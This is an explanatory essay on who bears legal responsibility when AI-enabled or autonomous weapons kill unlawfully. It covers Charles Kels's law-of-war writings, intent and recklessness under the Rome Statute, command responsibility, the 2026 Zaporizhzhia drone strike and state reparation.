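# Charles Kels on legal responsibility for harm done by military AI

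## Who Charles Kels is and what he has written on the law of war

Charles G. Kels is an American lawyer and a judge advocate, or uniformed military lawyer, in the US Air Force Reserve. Since about 2011 he has published essays on international humanitarian law, the rules on how war may be fought, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, and some weapons can select and attack a target on their own, so lawyers have begun to argue over who is legally responsible when such a weapon kills people unlawfully. None of Kels's known writings deals with AI or autonomous weapons. The closest is a short essay on drones, which does not address responsibility. He writes about the purpose of international humanitarian law and who is judged under it, so applying his views to AI takes some inference.

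He writes in a personal capacity, alongside a civilian career. The drone essay appeared in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, which lists him as a 2003 law graduate. By December 2012 he was an attorney for the Department of Homeland Security and a major in the Reserve. An undated note on Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes him as a major and a senior attorney for the American Medical Association, and it is unclear how that job fits with his government one. The Regulatory Review lists him in Homeland Security's Office of Health Affairs, which explains his articles on medical privacy and professional licensing. He was still a major in December 2016. Defense One, which published him in February 2019, lists him as a lieutenant colonel. Just Security, another forum for national security lawyers, gives the same rank and lists him as a senior attorney at Homeland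 Security.

### The terms of the debate

International humanitarian law regulates how wars are fought. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state was entitled to go to war. Cordula Droege, the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote for Just Security that humanitarian law accepts that both sides will kill, injure and destroy, but "prohibits them from dehumanizing their adversary". Two of its principles matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A strike that meets both requirements can still kill civilians, and it is lawful if the attackers also took proper precautions, so civilian deaths do not by themselves show that anyone broke the law, whether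 or not AI had a part in the strike.

An AI-enabled weapon is any weapon or targeting process that relies on AI, and the term covers a wide range of systems. Davit Khachatryan puts decision-support software at one end. It sifts data and shows a person patterns or anomalies, and a commander or operator normally has to approve any action. Platforms further along the range steer themselves, rank targets and in some cases fire without direct oversight.

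An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's directive of January 2023, which Heller (2023) quotes, includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". Heller notes that navies and armies have long used some of these systems for defence, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* reports that the Red Cross defines these weapons by the absence of "meaningful human intervention". That wording leaves more room for dispute, because someone has to decide whether an operator watching a screen is intervening meaningfully.

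The simplest argument that an accountability gap exists starts from the premise that a court can convict only a person, and usually only one who meant or knew what he was doing. If a machine made the choice that killed civilians, the people around it may have neither intended nor foreseen that choice, so nobody can be held responsible for a plainly unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch, the advocacy group, has made a version of this argument.

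The worry extends to systems that only advise. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) warn of a "dangerous accountability chasm" around decision-support systems. Their case study is Lavender and Gospel, two such systems in the Gaza war, and they consider human control over these tools an illusion. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, rejects the picture of a single machine replacing the soldier, since armed forces mostly pair people with machines. If that is right, much of the argument about responsibility will concern people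 who approved a machine's suggestion, and in those cases a court will at least have a human decision to examine.

Someone might be held legally responsible in three ways. Individual criminal liability applies to a person who committed, ordered or assisted a war crime, and it requires proof of a mental element, which is the intent, knowledge or other state of mind specified for that crime. Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Jenks and Roff (2022) note in *AI Enabled Weapons* that it can apply without evidence that the commander shared the subordinate's guilty state of mind. State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for, and repair, breaches of international law attributable to it.

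### Drones and the test of use

Kels wrote *Much Ado About Drones* soon after an American strike killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US-born al-Qaeda propagandist, in September 2011. He described scholars as worried about drones and politicians as enthusiastic about them. Legal scholars feared that drones invited excessive force, political scientists feared that leaders would go to war more easily with no troops at risk, and others feared that killing by screen would damage the people who did it. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, called drones "the only game in town". Kels preferred the view he attributed to soldiers, that the drone was one more step in a very old search for a way to strike an enemy who cannot strike back. He cited the historian John Keegan's account of medieval knights who executed captured crossbowmen because they thought the crossbow cowardly.

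Kels's main claim about the drone itself is that, unless its designers meant it to cause gratuitous pain or to hit innocents, "its morality is determined by how it is employed". The question in each case is whether the drone discriminates at least as well as whatever the military would have used instead.

Others have extended that reasoning to AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapon systems on the ground that the principle of distinction regulates uses of weapons far more than weapons themselves. It argues that it is a mistake to condemn all such systems as inherently indiscriminate because they may be unpredictable. Inferring the same conclusion from Kels's work would be shaky, because the drones he had in mind had crews who decided when to fire. Judging a weapon by its use assumes that the user knows roughly what it will do, and this is disputed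 for autonomous weapon systems. Kels's test helps to decide whether a strike was acceptable, but it gives little help in identifying who is responsible for an unacceptable one.

Kels worried more about the belief that war could be free of risk. He singled out Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who had argued that the 2011 Libya operation did not amount to "hostilities" needing approval from Congress, largely because American troops were in so little danger. Kels suspected that Koh would have condemned that argument in his work as a scholar.

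### A code that both sides used as a tool

*The Perilous Position of the Laws of War* (Kels, 2012) discusses how the laws of war apply to counterterrorism. The US government held that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies, and so could kill or detain their members wherever a host government was unable or unwilling to act. Critics in universities and human rights groups answered that wartime rules apply only on actual battlefields, and that elsewhere the state must follow human rights law, which allows killing only as a last resort. Kels thought both camps had misunderstood international humanitarian law. The government was using it to widen its own freedom of action and the critics were using it to restrict that freedom, and he believed that together they were weakening the law's legitimacy and moral force.

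He gets there by asking what kind of war this was under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which recognise two kinds. An international armed conflict needs a state on each side. After a drone killed an explosives expert, Haitham al-Yemeni, in Pakistan in 2005, a United Nations investigator asked which rules applied, and the Bush administration replied that it was in an international armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Kels says this cannot be correct, since al-Qaeda is not a state. That leaves non-international armed conflict, a category whose drafters had civil wars in mind. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had since ruled, in its *Tadić* case, that such a conflict requires fighting of a certain intensity and parties with a certain degree of organisation. Critics doubted that a loose terrorist network qualified.

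Kels concedes a good deal to them. He thinks a worldwide "non-international" conflict is close to a contradiction in terms, and he agrees that nobody should want to live under wartime rules in ordinary life. But he thinks an arrest-first rule would be unworkable for troops hunting fighters in remote country, and that fighting a way in to capture them might kill more people than a strike. He considers two proposals for breaking the deadlock. One would treat self-defence as a separate legal regime, outside both international humanitarian law and human rights law. He rejects it because it mixes the reasons for fighting into the rules for fighting, which are supposed to bind both sides equally, whoever is in the right. The other would add a category of transnational armed conflict. He is more favourable to this idea but points out that it is not yet part of international law.

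Kels bases his own answer on how soldiers learn the law. The Defense Department's policy is to comply with it in all military operations, however lawyers classify them, and the armed forces teach it as a code of honour. Kels has in mind an eighteen-year-old private, far from home and under enormous pressure, who needs clear rules rather than a debate about thresholds. He argues that opponents of targeted killing should challenge the political leaders who decided to use force, not the code. Otherwise, he warns, "lawlessness" may replace it, rather than the stricter human rights standard they want.

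Much of the argument depends on this last step, which is also the least well supported. Kels appeals to what has usually happened in armed hostilities, but his critics complained that many of the strikes took place away from any hostilities, where peacetime law was a real alternative. He partly concedes this when he allows that the criticism may have merit as an objection to using force at all.

A reader could infer two conflicting lessons about AI from the essay. If the private needs rules he can apply under fire, a targeting system whose workings he cannot follow threatens compliance. But adding a special code for machines to the existing rules might make those rules less clear.

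In a Lawfare post, *Folk International Law and the Application of LOAC in Counterterrorism Operations*, Kels criticised the Obama administration's Presidential Policy Guidance on counterterrorism operations, whose defenders said it went beyond what the law required. He thought it mixed human rights standards with wartime ones and left troops without a clear version of either. In his view, if the government wanted more restraint, it could have written that into the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force.

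### Whom the law judges

Kels came closest to the subject of responsibility in an exchange with the law professor Adil Haque that began in December 2016. Haque had proposed that international humanitarian law should apply from a state's first strike against an armed group, even if the *Tadić* threshold had not been met, so that flagrant violations would count as war crimes. Some feared that this would also bring in wartime permission to kill. Haque replied that humanitarian law only restricts and gives no such permission, and that human rights law continues to apply alongside it.

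Kels (2016), in *Contextualizing the Debate on First Strikes*, rejected that. He described international humanitarian law as a system of "licenses and limitations", and asked whether a speed limit of 75 miles an hour is not in some way permission to drive at 70. This is in tension with his 2012 essay, where he wrote that the law "does not enable hostilities". The two statements may be compatible, in that the law gives nobody a reason to start a war but, once a war has begun, removes the presumption that killing an enemy soldier is a crime.

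In his first *Letter to the Editor* in Just Security, Kels applies this to individuals. "We can hold a country's political leadership accountable for the crime of aggression," he writes, but soldiers answer only for how they fight, and one who follows the rules in an unjust war has done nothing that deserves condemnation. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but never looser. A soldier who breaks them can face a court-martial, but Kels treats the offence as a breach of military discipline. Kels does not draw the inference, but by the same logic, if an army ordered its crews to confirm every target an AI system proposes, a crew member who skipped the check would have disobeyed an order without necessarily committing a war crime.

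Haque answered in Just Security's *A Right to Fight?* that the soldier's "right" is only a limited immunity, which stops the enemy state from punishing him merely for taking part in the war. He also held more people responsible for aggression than Kels had, arguing that a senior military commander can have that immunity and still be guilty of planning or launching an aggressive war.

Much of the rest of the exchange concerned Kels's comparison of the battlefield to an ice hockey rink, where players may do things to each other that would be assault in the street, under rules that players largely developed themselves. Haque replied that ordinary criminal law still applies on the rink and excuses a body check because the players consented to it. In his second letter, *Response to A Right to Fight?*, Kels granted that consent matters but cited an American football case and a Canadian hockey case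 in which the judges gave weight to the customs of the game. On the cases alone, I think Haque has the better argument, because those judges were still applying ordinary law. Civilians in a war zone also have not consented to being harmed. Kels's case is stronger when he accuses Haque of presenting the law as it should be as the law that exists, because states have long read the law as permitting attacks on enemy combatants.

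Kels and Haque both accept that serious violations of international humanitarian law can be war crimes, so they disagree only about killings that comply with it. This disagreement bears on the accountability gap, though that is again an inference. In Kels's view, a compliant strike that kills civilians leaves no soldier to punish, and the law is meant to work that way. Some deaths from AI-enabled weapons that seem to show an accountability gap would then be lawful, though Haque's view implies that some of them might still violate human rights law.

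Kels wrote about accountability again in *Congress May Make It Impossible to End a War* (Defense One, 2019). The Senate had voted 70 to 26 for a text that warned against a hasty withdrawal from Syria and Afghanistan but expressly declined to authorise the use of force. Kels complained that under such measures the conflict stays unauthorised and "Congress remains unaccountable" while American troops remain in danger. He meant political accountability, in which legislators have to debate a war and vote on it, rather than anyone's liability for an unlawful strike.

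## Criminal responsibility of operators and commanders

### What a prosecutor must prove against the attacker

Lawyers who write about individual criminal liability for AI-enabled weapons usually start from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Three of the war crimes in its Article 8 cover most unlawful strikes in a war between states. The first two are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and intentionally directing one against civilian objects, meaning anything that is not a military target. The third is launching an attack knowing that it will do civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage expected. The proportionality rule that armies must follow does not include the word "clearly", so a commander can break that rule without committing a crime the ICC can try.

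Under Article 30 the prosecutor must normally prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", a phrase the ICC's appeal judges read in 2014 to mean virtual certainty. The requirement may be stricter for attacks on civilians. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo cites a 2008 ICC ruling for the view that such crimes require direct intent. On that reading, the attacker must have meant to target civilians, and foreseeing that some would die is not enough.

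Suppose an operator launches an autonomous weapon system at what he believes is a column of tanks, but the software classifies a bus as a tank and the weapon kills the passengers. The operator meant to launch but not to attack civilians, and Article 32 lets a defendant rely on a mistake of fact if it means he lacked the mental element. A charge of disproportionate attack also fails, because he expected no civilians to be there and so could not have known that the harm to them would be excessive.

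An officer who approves a false recommendation from a system such as Lavender is in much the same position, as long as he believed it. Bo quotes a press report in which a source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, mainly to check that the target was a man. A prosecutor could argue that someone who checks so little has no real belief about who the target is. But such a brief check comes closer to proving that the officer took a risk than that he meant to kill a civilian.

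Autonomy does not always help the defendant. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, but if someone launched the same swarm over a street he knew was full of shoppers, those words would be good evidence that he knew they would die, and it would hardly matter that the software chose the individual victims.

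### Whether recklessness is enough

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and a court that accepted it as enough for guilt could convict many more people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, and its trial judges read "wilfully" as covering recklessness but not negligence. ICC judges accepted a form of recklessness in a 2007 decision, but later rulings, including the one on virtual certainty, rejected it.

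Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises that domestic law can set a mental element lower than intent, though the gravity of international crimes weighs against convicting people without fault. Bo expects the test for unlawful attacks to shift towards knowledge and risk, so that a court would ask whether the user could foresee and understand the danger to civilians. The ICC's case law does not yet support this forecast.

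The disagreement also affects ordinary targeting errors. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, recounts a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 that killed more than 156 people, most of them children. American officials blamed outdated data that still marked the school as part of a military compound, rather than a fault in the technology. A United Nations fact-finding mission found the strike was likely a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Failing to verify a target may well be reckless, but on the ICC's present reading a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone for recklessness alone.

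Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in one launch out of twenty, and the errors are independent. An operator who fires it once takes a 5 per cent risk, which is far short of virtual certainty, though a court might call it reckless. A commander who orders a hundred launches can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will go wrong. If direct intent is required, even he has not directed an attack at civilians. The prosecutor would have to persuade the judges to treat the hundred launches as one attack and to find the foreseen harm clearly excessive. Bo points out that states have not agreed on what error rate is tolerable.

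Bo cites Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, who considers it unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the act of the person using the system. The answer seems clearer when the weapon works as designed. For example, a soldier who lays a mine is responsible for laying it, even though someone else's footstep sets it off.

### Command responsibility, element by element

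Article 28 of the Rome Statute and Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out the rules on command responsibility. The prosecutor must first show that a subordinate committed a crime, and then that the commander had effective control over that subordinate. Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish the crime, which rank alone does not prove.

The commander must also have known about the crime or had reason to. At the ICC, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" that his forces were committing crimes or about to, which Scharf and Bazzy describe as a negligence standard. Article 86 is narrower because the superior must have had information that should have led him to that conclusion. Under the Rome Statute, civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The ICC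 used this form of liability in its November 2024 warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, which allege attacks on civilians in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the case could lead the court to examine war crimes involving AI.

Finally, the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, or to punish it or report it to the authorities. Article 87 lists some of these measures, such as making sure that troops know the law. At the ICC the crime must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges relied partly on these requirements when they acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic.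 They found that the trial judges had not allowed enough for the difficulties of commanding troops in another country.

A machine cannot be the subordinate in a command responsibility case. The ICC tries only human beings, and a weapon has no state of mind, so it cannot commit the underlying crime. A commander can switch it off or have someone reprogram it, but he cannot punish it or hand it over for trial. A machine cannot be the guilty superior either, for the same reasons. The operator can be the subordinate, but if he honestly expected the strike to be lawful, he committed no crime for his commander to answer for. So when a prosecutor cannot prove the operator's mental element, the command responsibility case usually fails too, however careless the commander was.

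Scharf and Bazzy want judges to solve this by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". The duty to train troops would become a duty to test the system and correct its errors, and the duty to prevent crimes would require commanders to monitor it and be able to override it. Punishment would fall on the people behind the system, and developers and procurement officers would also count as commanders. Scharf and Bazzy admit that it is hard to say what a commander should have known about a system whose reasoning he cannot see. A defendant could also cite Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which requires judges to construe crimes strictly and forbids them to extend definitions by analogy. A programmer who has never given a soldier an order, and could not punish one, does not have effective control in any sense the courts have used so far.

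Charging the commander with his own decision to deploy the weapon is simpler. If he sends it into a crowded market knowing that it cannot tell fighters from civilians, judges can infer that he meant to attack civilians, as international courts have sometimes done with indiscriminate shelling. No subordinate needs to have committed a crime. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that commanders must be able to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, and that they cannot lawfully use a system they do not reliably understand in the setting where they deploy it. He also thinks that an audit trail can sharpen accountability by supplying evidence against a commander. The foreseeability duty is strict, but a commander who breaches it has not necessarily committed a crime, and the prosecutor still has to prove what he knew.

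### Whether the accountability gap is new

The best-known case for a responsibility gap is *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It accepted that a commander or operator who deployed a fully autonomous weapon to commit a crime could be guilty. But it argued that command responsibility would not cover unlawful acts that nobody intended or foresaw, because a robot cannot commit a crime or be punished, and its superior may have no warning of what it will do. It added that victims who sued for damages would face the legal immunity of armed forces and their contractors, and would struggle to prove that the weapon was defective. The report concluded that states should ban such weapons before anyone fielded them.

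Heller replied in 2023 that war between humans already leaves the same gap. A soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians is not a criminal if he had no reason to suspect a fault. Nor is a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and destroys it. Heller therefore thinks a gap created by autonomous weapon systems should count against them only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

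Bo agrees that the gap already exists but denies that anyone has to accept it. She attributes it partly to the choices of states, which wrote the law mainly to punish intended harm and have shown little will to pursue unintended harm. She draws on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike involves so many people that each can blame someone else. For example, the analyst feels pushed by the commander into giving a low casualty estimate, and the commander believes he acted on good information. AI adds more people to this process, including those who label the training data.

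She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Militaries publish too little about human targeting errors to provide a baseline, and a model's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield. Many errors also have both human and machine causes, as when a badly designed system makes a person's mistake almost unavoidable. She worries, too, that courts will convict the wrong people. After accidents in highly automated aircraft, investigators kept blaming pilots even as control moved to the software.

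Heller is right on the narrow point that an honest mistake does not become a crime because software contributed to it. Critics who call every unpunished death a gap are asking for more than the law demands of human soldiers. His prediction about accuracy is much less well supported, and even if it came true, it would reduce the number of deaths without making anyone answerable for those that still occurred. Bo is persuasive on why so few cases reach court, but her remedy would require changing the mental element or creating new forms of liability for omissions. When she wrote in May 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon system or any other AI-enabled targeting system.

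*Machines Under Command* is an essay in The American Mind, a magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank. It proposes that commanders control autonomous weapon systems with the three statuses they already use for air defences. Under "weapons hold" crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. A permissive status might suit the Taiwan Strait in a declared conflict, where there would be few civilian ships, while in central Tehran a human would have to authorise each engagement. Whoever sets a system to weapons free "owns the consequences", just as he would with a human crew.

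The proposal would make it easier to find the responsible officer, since the order has a name and a time attached to it, but the order would not by itself make him guilty. A commander can be held responsible within the military for a bad result, and lose his post over it, without the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. If the accountability that applies to human crews also applies to machines, as in the essay's comparison, then so does the gap that Heller describes. The proposal would help a prosecutor most when a commander chose "weapons free" for a city, because the order would show that he had considered the surroundings and accepted the danger.

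### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. They told him that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise, but it hit a wall on the way.

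The investigators inferred autonomy from the lack of antennas and from small Nvidia computers on board. They said the computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images and the code that listed its target types. This is decent evidence, but all of it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), adds that the newspaper's journalists photographed the computers inside two other drones. It also notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Ruberry (2026) covered the story for the news site Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but he relied on the same report and does not independently confirm it.

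Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is a serious problem for a prosecutor who charges them with attacking civilians. But according to Kramer, the operators also chose the station. The better charge is therefore attacking a civilian object. The prosecutor would have to prove that the station was not a military target, that the operators knew the facts that made it civilian, and that they meant to attack it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the deaths. It also would not matter that the drone missed, because the ICC's definition of this crime does not require any damage.

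Moffett similarly concludes that the civilians were not the target but that treating all fuel canisters as targets "likely amounts to a war crime". That depends on what the station was for, because fuel that supplies an army can be a lawful target. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If the defence showed that the army used this station, the prosecutor would have to argue instead that the attack was disproportionate, and prove that the operator knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. That would be hard if he expected the drone to hit a tank rather than a wall beside people running for shelter.

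The ICC has already paired these charges in a case that did not involve AI. In March 2024 it issued warrants for two senior Russian officers, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. They are accused of attacking civilian objects, and of causing clearly excessive harm where an installation might have counted as a military target. The court can try Russians for crimes on Ukrainian territory even though Russia has not joined it, but it would first need custody of them. Ukraine's courts are a likelier venue, and they can try defendants in their absence. Ukrainian criminal law also treats foreseeing harm and consciously accepting it as intent, so a prosecutor there could try to build a case on the risk to bystanders.

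The simplest case against the commander is that he ordered the attack on the station. The prosecutor would need the order, or enough of a pattern to infer one. Such a pattern may exist, since Ukraine, according to Meduza, dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May, two months before the deaths. Without proof of an order, the prosecutor could turn to command responsibility. The operator's attack on a civilian object would be the underlying crime, so the machine's lack of a guilty mind would not matter. The prosecutor would have to show that the commander controlled the unit, knew or should have known that it was attacking civilian sites, and did nothing to stop or punish it. The earlier strikes would help to prove knowledge. If the station was a lawful target, this case fails, and so does the one against the operator.

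"Developer" could mean two different parties here. One is Nvidia, which made the computer, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the product in Russia, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the company says it cannot track each device through resellers. The ICC cannot try companies, and no public information suggests that any Nvidia employee knew of the attack or wanted to help with it.

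The people who trained the drone to find propane tanks are more exposed to prosecution. Hassan and Osman argue in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who supply the means for such crimes are highly likely to be liable under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute. That seems too confident, because the provision covers only those who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer can say that he was building a weapon to use against army fuel depots. Article 25(3)(d) is easier to satisfy, because it covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if he knows that the group intends to commit it. Training images of civilian petrol stations, or messages about test results from Zaporizhzhia, could be strong evidence of that knowledge.

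## Responsibility of the state

### Attribution, breach and reparation

An operator who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank has probably committed no crime, but his state may still owe compensation for the deaths. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes the state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The more general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, a non-treaty text that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. International courts treat most of these rules as customary law, which applies to states whatever treaties they have joined.

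Under the Articles, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state, and an army is one of those organs. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a crew launches an autonomous weapon system outside the area its orders allow, the launch is still attributable to the state.

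Neither text mentions machines or needs to, because soldiers choose the weapon, set its limits and launch it. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that it becomes difficult to attribute a system's actions to a state when the system behaves unpredictably and without specific human direction. That is hard to reconcile with Article 7, which makes a state responsible even for a soldier who defies his orders. The state can hardly avoid responsibility just because its weapon did something unexpected. Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, accepts that some military AI causes conceptual problems for individual responsibility but finds that it raises no unique issues for state responsibility. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines theories that treat a strike as the weapon's own act. Even if a court adopted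 one of them, the state would still have decided to field and launch the weapon.

Attribution is harder when the people running the system are not soldiers. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as the state's only if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company that only sells targeting software to an army does not usually meet that test, but the army's use of the software is still attributable to the state.

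A state responsible for a breach must stop it if it is continuing and make full reparation, which can mean restoring what it took, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. For an AI-enabled weapon, stopping the breach might mean withdrawing a model with a known fault from every unit that uses it, which convicting one operator would not achieve.

The Articles contain no general requirement of fault, so a claimant does not have to identify a guilty person. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* says that existing law is hard to apply partly because it is difficult to trace who programmed, activated or authorised an attack. This is a serious obstacle for a prosecutor, but a claimant state may need to show only that the weapon belonged to the other side's forces and that its use broke a rule.

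In June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele, killing dozens of civilians. The claims commission that the two states set up after the war was not convinced that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It thought that pilot error or wrong targeting data in the aircraft's computers might explain the strike. In 2004 it nevertheless held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) cites the same commission's treatment of landmines, which, like autonomous weapons, kill without a human choosing the victim. Mekele seems the closer parallel to AI because bad data may have caused the deaths, and the commission held Eritrea liable without having to decide whether it had.

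### When a breach depends on what the attacker knew

The claimant must still prove that the state broke a rule, and some rules refer to the attacker's state of mind. The principle of distinction forbids armies to "make civilians the object of attack", as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* quotes it. On a narrow reading, this forbids only deliberate attacks on civilians, so a classification error would not breach it. Proportionality likewise depends on the harm the attacker expected, or that a reasonable commander would have expected. A state can therefore escape responsibility for some of the same reasons as its soldiers.

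The duty to take precautions gives a claimant a better chance, because it depends on what was feasible and an honest but careless mistake can breach it. But nobody has settled what it requires of an army that uses AI. It might require testing in the same weather and terrain as the attack, or a minimum time for a human to check each recommendation, or neither. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, begin their analysis of state responsibility with the problem of identifying the breach. In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, they conclude that violations will remain hard to discern until states clarify what humanitarian law permits, requires and prohibits.

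International law also has no settled rule on whether to combine the knowledge of different officials when judging what a state knew. Suppose an army's testers record that a classifier confuses buses with tanks in snow, but nobody tells the unit that uses it. The operator who fires in a snowstorm is innocent, and his commander may be too. A claimant could argue that the state knew of the flaw through the testers' report, and so failed to take a feasible precaution when it let the unit fire. This argument is attractive because a government could otherwise protect itself by keeping its operators ignorant. But a tribunal might consider only what the people planning the attack knew or could have found out.

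Boutin finds state responsibility for military AI underexplored and notes that most of the debate has focused on autonomous weapon systems. This leaves out many of the likelier disputes, such as those over decision-support software. There, the state may be responsible because it trained its officers badly or gave them too little time, even though a human approved every strike.

### Courts and payment

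Tim McFarland covers the whole subject in *Accountability* (2020), a chapter of his book on autonomous weapon systems and the law of armed conflict. He rejects the suggestion that autonomy creates an accountability gap that would make the law ineffective, and he finds that autonomy would not greatly affect how state responsibility operates. But he thinks the law of state responsibility is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently by itself, and the record of claims over ordinary weapons supports him.

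An international court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was able to sue Uganda over its invasion because both had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. Congo filed the case in 1999, won on most of its claims in 2005, and was awarded $325 million in 2022. Neither Russia nor the United States accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, so a state that wants to sue them needs a treaty that covers the particular dispute. The families of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia cannot take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights either, because Russia left that court's system in September 2022. They can submit claims to a register of war damage that the Council of Europe set up for Ukraine, but the register only records claims and has no money to pay them.

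Victims who sue in a national court usually face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing suits over Nazi massacres and forced labour, so immunity applies even to grave crimes. Suing the attacking state in its own courts is often no easier. The American statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims arising from its forces' wartime combat activities. Mako adds that a claimant whose case proceeds may find the evidence almost impossible to obtain, particularly when the system's design and training data are classified. This may be the biggest practical difference for claims over AI, because the physical evidence that can identify a bomb's maker, such as a fragment, cannot explain why a model chose a target.

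That leaves payments that states make voluntarily. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Just Security reported that the military disciplined 16 service members for violating the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but ruled out criminal charges because it considered the violations unintentional. Despite these findings, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed as a gesture of condolence, without accepting that it owed anything. A state that sets the amount itself has little financial reason to take more care.

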